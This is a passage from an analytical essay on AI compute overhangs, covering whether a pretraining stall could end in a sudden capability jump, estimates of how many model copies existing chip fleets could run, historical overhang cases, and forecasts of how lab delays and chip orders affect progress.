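Labs run experiments all the time, so they will probably find a successor while it is still weak and improve it gradually, without a sudden jump in progress. The transformer fits this pattern because it already outperformed the LSTM in small tests.

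But an early discovery doesn't guarantee slow progress. Reasoning models also started modestly, and labs then increased the compute for reinforcement learning tenfold every few months. Early discovery gives people some warning, but the compute already installed determines how fast labs can then scale up the method.

The objection fails for a method that labs ignore for years because it looks worse than its rivals in every affordable test. If someone then tried it at a large scale, the jump would be larger and come with less warning. The recent history of language models has no clear example of this, though a good method that everyone had dropped would be hard to detect.

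### Millions of copies

Perhaps the successor will need very little compute. A company could then train a much better model on a few thousand chips, and owning a million more would make no difference to the training run.

The spare chips would still matter once training ended, because they could run copies of the model. Suppose the new model uses 450 billion parameters for each token. It then needs about 9 × 10^11 FLOP per token, and a copy that writes 50 tokens a second needs 4.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s. At 10% utilization, Anthropic's fleet of December 2025 could run

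(1.19 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.1 / (4.5 × 10^13) ≈ 2.6 million copies.

Together they would write about 11 trillion tokens a day. If the new method also made the model ten times smaller, the same calculation would give 26 million copies.

Memory limits lower these numbers somewhat. If each H100-equivalent has 80 GB, each of the 2.6 million copies gets about 36 GB, which must hold its cache and a share of the model's weights. An H100 can read its full memory only about 42 times a second, so copies with long contexts would write more slowly than 50 tokens a second unless speculative decoding helped. The estimate is therefore reasonable for short tasks but too high for long ones.

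If anyone could download the model, copies could also run on chips the developer doesn't own. The 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents operating worldwide at the end of 2025 could have run 26 to 35 million copies, but only if their owners had stopped using them for anything else.

During a stall, a company can run more copies of its model because its fleet keeps growing while the model stays the same size. If the fleet triples every year, the company can run nine times as many copies after two years. If training compute had instead grown fivefold a year, the usual balance between model size and training text would have made the model five times larger by then, and the company could have run only 1.8 times as many copies.

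Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that extra compute speeds up AI research by supplying more AI researchers and letting them run more experiments in parallel. But these uses compete for the same chips, so a lab that used all its chips to run AI researchers would have none left for their experiments. In Greenblatt's model of software progress, ten times as much research labor with the same R&D compute speeds up progress only 3.5-fold.

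Even without a stall, labs run large numbers of copies of their current models on these fleets, but millions of copies of a system that needs constant supervision don't amount to a jump. The jump would have to come from what the new model could do. The fleet would then let that ability spread through research and the economy in weeks, without waiting for new data centers.

### Overhangs in other technologies

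If pauses often led to jumps, the history of technology should contain examples. A researcher at AI Impacts looked for them in several hundred graphs of technological progress. An example had to show a steady trend, then a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a ban, and then rapid growth back to the trend because an important input had improved during the pause. The graphs came mainly from a database with 135 entries on costs and production, and from 21 case studies of sudden progress.

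The closest match was the land speed record. Cars kept getting faster until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and large improvements didn't resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, and in 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record. Speeds then rose extremely fast for two years, almost reached the prewar trend and stopped rising. Few people had much at stake in this record, and the most expensive cars cost only tens of millions of dollars. With more funding, someone might have tried a jet engine sooner.

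Alcohol production in the United States seemed a promising test case because industry in general became much more efficient during Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933. There are no good cost figures for both before and after, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in cost.

The researcher concluded that overhangs of this kind are uncommon and shouldn't be the default expectation for AI. Even people who want to deregulate nuclear power don't expect one. They hope building reactors could become about ten times cheaper, as it was in the 1960s, but don't claim that costs would drop to where the 1960s trend would have taken them by now.

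A reader offered the naval treaties between the world wars as a counterexample. The treaties nearly stopped the building of new battleships until they lapsed in 1936, while aircraft kept improving. The reader counted each small escort carrier as 0.3 of a large one and found that the US Navy went from 7.3 aircraft carriers at the start of the war to 61.2 in 1945. The researcher then found tonnage figures that seemed to show catch-up growth for the United States and perhaps Italy, but for no other great power. A naval history writer later persuaded the researcher that these figures were unreliable, and in places wrong by a factor of about ten.

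Another participant pointed out that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war. This seems the better explanation, since the country would have expanded its fleet enormously even without an earlier treaty limiting it. The example does show how fast a country can redirect its industry given a strong enough motive.

Two cases that the researcher set aside may be the most relevant to a pretraining stall. Progress in optical cables and particle accelerators paused when existing designs could not be improved much further, and sped up when engineers found new ones. The cables match the expected pattern very well, with a trend, a pause and a full return to the trend. A new generation of cable usually needed one major change, but the fourth needed three at once. It came late and brought a larger improvement.

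No law caused these pauses, so they are weak evidence about bans on AI, which the researcher was studying. They are closer to a pretraining stall, where the old method yields smaller gains and labs look for another. But the researcher noticed them because their graphs had the right shape, so we can't use them to estimate how often a technical pause ends in a jump. New designs also seem to have caused the growth in both cases, without a stock of unused equipment to draw on.

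Newman gives a better example of existing equipment speeding something up. The World Wide Web went from an obscure technical standard to a household name very quickly in the 1990s because offices and homes already had telephone lines and computers, many with modems. Use of the technology jumped more than the technology itself, so the example is closer to the argument about copies than to the one about larger training runs.

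### The six-week delay at Anthropic

A small stall is in progress. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a delay of this length is "very substantial" in such a close race.

The AI Futures Project used its own model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the six-week delay. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. In the model, Anthropic recovers nearly all the lost time because it keeps doing research while the pretraining run waits. Its fleet also keeps growing, by about 13% in six weeks if it triples every year, so the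 run can start on more chips.

Amodei can still be right that the delay is costly. A lab that releases its model six weeks later may lose customers to a competitor, even if the delay hardly changes when dangerous capabilities arrive across the field.

The same group's estimates for other measures suggest which uses of compute matter most in its models:

| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
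|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| Labs wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| Labs wait 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| Labs cap capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 | About a year | A rapid, AI-driven acceleration of AI research |

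The last estimate comes from Dean and Larsen, whose invented company spends 64% of its compute on such research before the cap. The delays aren't strictly comparable, because the milestones differ and Anthropic's delay happens only once, while labs would repeat the waiting periods with every new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's latest model to estimate delays to a later milestone, superintelligence. They found that a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They explain that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the newest.

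If these estimates are roughly right, most progress comes from experiments, reinforcement learning and AI researchers, and a single pretraining run adds little. A short pretraining stall would then slow progress so little that there would be almost nothing to catch up on. This is also a reason to expect the successor sooner, since the chips used to search for it would stay in use.

Labs might eventually exhaust what they can get out of an old base model, so the effect of six weeks can't simply be scaled up to a stall of several years. Larsen and colleagues are unsure how much further post-training can go without better pretraining, but they find it plausible that existing base models are good enough to produce an AI that matches the best human AI researchers. All these figures come from one group's model, which nobody can check against a real stall.

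### The length of the stall and the flow of orders

A long stall gives the fleet more time to grow, but only if companies keep buying chips. If investors build in steps, as Epoch AI expects, a stall that hurt revenue would soon reduce orders. The AI Impacts researcher made a related point about bans. Jet engines kept improving when racing cars did not, because aircraft makers paid for the engines, but AI is a major market for GPUs and the only one for TPUs. A general slump in AI would therefore slow down chips, its most important input. Investors might return quickly after the slump, but researchers who had changed careers would take longer.

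Suppose a company's last run before the stall used 10% of its fleet for 100 days. When it finds a successor, it commits half of its fleet for the same length of time. If orders continue, the fleet triples every year. If they stop, the fleet doubles in the first year, as chips already on order arrive, and then stays the same size. The table gives the largest possible run as a multiple of the last one:

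| Length of the stall | Orders continue | Orders stop | Old trend (fivefold a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 year | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 years | 45 | 10 | 25 |
| 3 years | 135 | 10 | 125 |
| 4 years | 405 | 10 | 625 |

If the company keeps ordering chips, it has enough compute to return to the old trend after a stall of up to about three years. If it stops ordering, it has enough only for a stall of less than about 17 months. Ageing makes little difference because nearly all the chips would still work after four years.

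In every row, a factor of five comes from giving the new run a larger share of the fleet. The company can do this only once, and afterwards its runs can grow only as fast as its fleet. It could also have done this without a stall, if it had found a method that justified taking the compute from other uses.

How abrupt the change would feel depends on how long the company takes to use the chips. At the old pace, the scale of training would take about 2.4 years to grow 45-fold and about 1.4 years to grow tenfold. In the fast case, with a new model out three months after the discovery, either increase would be a large, sudden jump. In the slow case, with a new model out after 19 months, a company that had kept ordering chips through a two-year stall would scale up about one and a half times as fast as it did before the stall, and one that had stopped ordering would scale up slightly more slowly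 than before.
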